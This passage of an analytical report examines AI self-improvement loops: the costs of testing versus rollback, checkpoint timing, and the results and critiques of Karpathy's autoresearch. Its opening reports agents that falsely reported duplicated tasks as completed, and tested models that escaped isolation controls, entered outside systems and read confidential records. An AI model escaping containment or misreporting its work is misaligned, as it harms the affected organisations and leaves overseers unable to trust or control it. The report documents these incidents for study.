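*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines records of agents using simulated everyday apps. In the cases studied, an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code and continued. An estimated 24.6% of these recoveries did lasting harm. Two thirds of the harmful ones duplicated an action, and the rest deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that searched for repeated requests found only 41% of the harmful cases.

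The agents' own reports are little help in detecting duplicated actions. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), agents duplicated at least one action in 1,279 runs and reported the task as completed in 90% of them. Both experiments studied agents recovering from failed tasks, but an agent that resumes unfinished work after a harness rollback could make the same mistakes.

Several incidents in 2026 show how far outside effects can reach, although none began with a self-modification. In July, models that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models reached the real systems of three organisations during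 tests, and that code published by one model ran on 15 outside computers. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that models under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations, none of which had noticed, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). Restoring or deleting the models would not have made those records confidential again.

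## How much advance testing and rollback speed up improvement

Testing and rollback limit the damage from bad proposals, but they don't make the proposals any better, and they use time and computation that could have gone into new ones. Whether they speed up improvement depends on how many proposals are good and how much time and computation the checking takes.

### The expected gain per unit of computation

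An earlier section compared what a cycle gains from good changes with what it loses from bad ones. Dividing the difference by the cost of a trial gives the pace of improvement:

gain per unit of computation = (p × a × g − (1 − p) × b × h) ÷ (c + t)

As before, p is the share of proposals that are good, a and b are the shares of good and bad candidates that the gate accepts, and g and h are the average gain and loss. Each trial uses an amount c of resources to propose and build the candidate and an amount t to test it.

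Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of proposals are good and every change raises or lowers performance by 1%. A system that adopts every proposal gains 0.3% and loses 0.7% per trial on average, a net loss of 0.4%. With a test that accepts 80% of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones, it gains 0.24% and loses 0.035%, a net gain of 0.205%. If testing doubles the computation per trial, the net gain is about 0.10% for the same computation as one untested trial.

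With a budget of 100 units, the system could make 100 untested changes and end up about 33% worse, or run 50 tested trials and end up about 11% better.

In this example, if more than about 62% of proposals are good, adopting all of them untested is a better use of computation than testing them. That may help explain why ELITE, the method described earlier that skips benchmark tests, did so well. If fewer than about 6% are good, even the tested system gets worse on average, because the 5% of bad proposals that pass the tests outweigh the good ones.

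If a bad change causes a 5% loss instead of 1%, the gain from the same test falls from 0.205% to 0.065% per trial. Better proposals can help about as much as better tests. With the original 1% loss, a perfect test would raise the gain to 0.30% per trial, while keeping the same test and raising the share of good proposals from 30% to 40% would raise it to 0.29%.

### When to test first and when to undo later

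Without rollback, a bad change does harm for as long as it stays in use. With rollback, its cost is

harm per day × days until detection + cost of restoration

Suppose a change would normally stay in use for N days, detection takes D days, and restoration costs R. With g and h now measured per day, the expected value of one proposal is:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Test first, never undo | p × a × g × N − (1 − p) × b × h × N − t |
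| Adopt, then undo if harmful | p × g × N − (1 − p) × (h × D + R) |
| Test first, then undo if harmful | p × a × g × N − (1 − p) × b × (h × D + R) − t |

In this example, one unit is 1% of a day's output. A good change adds one unit a day for 100 days, and a bad one loses one unit a day. Testing reduces output by 10 units and restoration by 2. The other numbers are unchanged.

| Days until detection | Test only | Undo only | Both |
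|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 27.9 | 13.9 |
| 30 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 12.9 |
| 90 | 10.5 | −34.4 | 10.8 |

If bad changes show up within a day, the system should adopt every change without testing it first and undo the ones that fail. Testing would do more harm than it prevents, and it would also reject a fifth of the good changes. If bad changes take a month to show up, the system should both test changes in advance and undo the ones that fail.

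Adding a test to rollback is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × (1 − b) × (h × D + R) > t + p × (1 − a) × g × N

The left side is the harm the test prevents. The right side is the resources the test uses plus the value of the good changes it wrongly rejects. In the example, the two sides are equal when detection takes about 22 days.

A severe fault can justify testing even if someone notices it at once. If a bad change destroys a quarter of a day's output within minutes, the loss is at least 25 units, enough to make testing worthwhile here. Detection comes too late for harm that nobody can undo, such as a leaked file, so only a test or a sandbox helps.

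Adding rollback to a test is worthwhile whenever restoring the old version does less harm than keeping the fault, provided that monitoring takes few resources. The table leaves out the resources that monitoring uses and any good changes undone by mistake.

A canary deployment reduces the harm a bad change does per day. If only 5% of users get the new version, a bad change in the example loses 1.5 units over 30 days, plus 2 for restoration. However, the other 95% have to wait for good changes.

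### Why small faults take longest to find

Suppose an agent does 500 tasks a day and normally succeeds at half of them. An operator flags a problem when the success rate is three standard errors below normal. A change that lowers the rate by 10 percentage points takes about 225 tasks, or half a day, to detect, and causes about 22 extra failures in that time. If the rate falls by only 1 point, detection takes about 22,500 tasks, or 45 days, and the change causes about 225 extra failures.

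In general, the number of tasks needed to detect a fault grows with the square of 1/h, so the total harm before detection grows with 1/h. A fault one tenth as large does ten times as much damage before anyone can be reasonably sure it exists. The agent may also adopt many more changes in those 45 days, which makes it harder to restore the earlier version.

More data doesn't help if nobody measures the right thing, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

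### How often to save a checkpoint

For faults that strike at random, such as a broken chip during a training run, John W. Young published a formula in 1974 for how often to save:

interval = √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × mean time between failures)

If saving takes 5 minutes and the machines fail every 600 minutes on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 600), or about 77 minutes.

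The formula balances two losses. Saving every τ minutes uses a share 5/τ of the time. A failure destroys the work since the last checkpoint, which is half an interval on average, so failures waste a share τ/(2 × 600). At 77 minutes, each loss is about 6.5%, for a total of 13%. Saving every 20 minutes or every 300 minutes would waste about 27%. The interval doesn't have to be exact, since saving every hour wastes only slightly more than 13%.

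Young's formula suits bad design changes less well because it assumes that someone notices a failure at once, so the latest checkpoint is sound. If a bad change goes unnoticed for 30 days, a system that saves every 77 minutes will have made about 560 checkpoints that contain it. Restarting from any of them brings the fault back, whereas after a chip failure a run can usually restart with a replacement chip and continue.

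Bad design changes enter when the system adopts them, not at random, so the best time to save a checkpoint is just before each adoption. The system should keep each checkpoint for at least as long as a fault might go unnoticed.

### What autoresearch achieved

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) provides some measured yields to compare with the model. Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, gave a coding agent a small program that trains a language model. The agent may edit the file containing the model and training loop, but not the code that prepares the data and scores the result. It makes a change, trains for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. The score is the number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. One chip can run about 12 trials an hour.

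Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran about 700 trials over two days and found 20 improvements. Together they cut the training time of a larger, but still fairly small, model by 11%. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports a drop from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. One improvement added a missing multiplier to the attention mechanism, which determines how much each word draws on earlier ones. Others corrected poor settings in the optimiser.

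The agent therefore kept about 3% of its trials. If the 20 changes helped equally, each cut the training time by about 0.6%, or an average of roughly 0.016% per trial. The illustration's 0.205% per trial was about 12 times as high. The gate must also have been stricter than the illustration's, because a gate that accepted 5% of bad candidates would have kept about 35 of them, more than the 20 changes the agent kept in total.

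The 700 trials took about 58 chip-hours. The larger model trains on eight chips, so saving 0.22 hours per run saves about 1.8 chip-hours. The savings would make up for the chip-hours used in the trials after about 33 training runs, not counting the resources needed to run the agent. A laboratory that trains a model only once wouldn't save chip-hours overall unless the same changes also helped with bigger models.

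According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, Karpathy said the improvements carried over from a model with 12 layers to one with 24. It's unclear how much of the benefit carried over, because the small model's gain was measured in bits per byte and the larger model's in hours. The result at 24 layers also doesn't show what would happen in a frontier model.

Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. He had told the agent to look for ideas in another project, a version of NanoGPT that many people had already improved. The agent then tried new model parts as well as new settings, and some of them helped. A person had therefore improved the agent's proposals by pointing it to a better source.

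Others have used the same kind of loop for different tasks. Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the software company Shopify, reported a 19% gain from 37 trials on one of the company's AI models, according to Kahn. He also used a variant of the loop to make Liquid, Shopify's template engine, 53% faster at reading and rendering templates, as Willison notes. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best program for matching recitations of the Quran to the text was about ten times as good on held-out data as one that people had refined over months. People mostly publish the runs that worked, so these cases are weak evidence of the typical gain.

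In all these cases the agent improved something other than itself. They measure how well the loop of proposing, testing and keeping changes works, but the improved model or template engine didn't write the next proposal.

### Replications and criticisms

SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on cloud computers, gave the agent 16 chips for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 trials, of which about 700 gave valid results. The score fell from 1.003 to 0.974. The whole run cost under $300.

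| Trials | What the agent mainly changed | Score at the end | Improvement per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Training settings | 0.981 | 0.011 |
| 200–420 | Width of the model | 0.977 | 0.0018 |
| 420–560 | Settings for the wider model | 0.975 | 0.0014 |
| 560–700 | Optimiser | 0.974 | 0.0007 |
| 700–910 | Combinations of settings | 0.974 | less than 0.0001 |

Even some of the middle gains are doubtful. Three of the chips were faster H200s, which completed more training steps in five minutes and scored about 0.005 better with identical code. That is more than the whole improvement from trial 420 onwards. SkyPilot says the 0.975 came from an H200 but doesn't say which chip produced the 0.977, so a change of chip could account for the difference.

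The agent noticed the difference between the chips and began screening ideas on the slower ones before confirming the best on the H200s. Confirming them on the H200s was useful because one setting sometimes performed better on the slower chips but consistently performed worse on the H200s.

SkyPilot estimates that one chip would have needed about 72 hours to reach the same score. The 16 chips took eight hours but used about 1.8 times as much computation (128 chip-hours).

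Some critics argue that autoresearch mostly repeats what automated tuning programs have done for years. Karpathy replied that an agent can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier trials, but he acknowledged that it tends to do something like tuning without more specific instructions. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) found the same tendency on a different task.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM agents with standard tuning programs. Each method had 24 hours of training time and three separate runs, starting from a score of about 0.991, where lower is better. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 and editing the code freely reached 0.9770 on average. TPE, a standard tuning program, adjusted only 14 settings and reached 0.9768, a difference far too small to matter. A hybrid of Opus 4.6 and another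 tuning program did best, at 0.9739.

These results suggest that much of the early gain comes from settings that a simpler program could find. But people chose the ranges that TPE searched, and stronger models have appeared since. None of the methods made meaningful progress after 300 trials.

Five-minute runs may also favour changes that speed up early learning but limit the final result. SkyPilot's agent rejected deeper models partly because they couldn't complete enough training steps in five minutes, though they might have performed better than the shallower ones in a longer run. The 11% gain on the larger model shows that at least some of Karpathy's changes don't have this problem.

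### Where more testing stops helping

When the remaining gains are small, noise makes them hard to confirm. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) repeated identical five-minute runs and found that their scores varied by roughly 0.0003 to 0.0005. If the standard deviation is 0.0004, a test with 80% power and a 5% false acceptance rate needs about two runs of each version to confirm a gain of 0.001. Confirming a gain of 0.0001 takes about 200 runs of each, or 33 hours on one chip, which is enough time to try 400 new ideas.

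Some compromises require less computation. In Gao, Fang and Zitnik's *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents repeats a trial with a new random seed only when the gain is small enough to be noise. In a contest to train a language model that fits into 16 megabytes, OpenAI accepts a new record only if it beats the old one by a set margin and repeated runs make luck an unlikely explanation. Changes that only make the program faster are exempt from this rule.

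Repeating the training matters because a recipe can produce a good model by luck. Wu and colleagues point out that proving one trained model is better doesn't prove that its training recipe is better, since another run may turn out differently.

Testing each idea more carefully means testing fewer ideas, because both use the same trial budget. In the earlier illustration, 30% of proposals are good and each change is plus or minus 1%. Suppose one unit of testing measures a change with a standard error of 2 percentage points, building a candidate also uses one unit, and the gate uses the cut-off that gives the highest average gain.

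| Units of testing | Good candidates accepted | Bad candidates accepted | Gain per trial | Gain per unit of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 9% | 0.047% | 0.024% |
| 4 | 72% | 8% | 0.161% | 0.032% |
| 16 | 96% | 1% | 0.280% | 0.016% |

The longest test leads to the best decisions, but it produces half as much improvement per unit of computation as the medium-length test. The Statistical Gödel Machine also needed far more tests to reach slightly better final scores.

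A longer test makes more sense when a false acceptance has lasting effects. *Build, Don't Play* (2026), which describes agents that develop a player for a digital card game, warns that a result due to noise can enter the shared record and steer later work. Its agents must therefore try to refute each finding before they add it. In the model, a false finding raises h because the harm it does includes the later trials it misdirects.

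The share of good proposals usually falls as a system improves, so a gate that worked well at the start can do harm later. With the original gate, which accepts 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, the gain per trial falls from 0.205% when 30% of proposals are good to 0.035% when 10% are. When only 3% are good, the system loses about 0.025% per trial, and the gate would have to accept less than about 2.5% of bad candidates to prevent a loss.

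Gao and colleagues tested autoresearch on a model that their own agents had already improved, and it found nothing to keep in 100 trials. At a 3% success rate, as in Karpathy's run, all 100 trials would fail about 5% of the time, so the rate had probably fallen. The agents in *AutoScientists*, which criticise each other's proposals before running them and pursue several lines of research at once, still found seven improvements from the same starting point. The single agent in autoresearch had apparently run out of good proposals while improvements were still possible.

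The rule for keeping changes can narrow the search. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) notes that keeping only immediate improvements forces an agent to improve step by step, and that this affects which ideas it tries. An archive can help by preserving changes that only later lead to improvements.

The NanoGPT contest shows how long improvement can continue when new ideas keep coming. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in 77 steps, according to METR (2026). The first 20 records mostly applied or adapted known methods, and one used a new method. From January 2025 on, a third of the records used new methods. METR can't say what share of proposals succeeded, because nobody recorded the failures.
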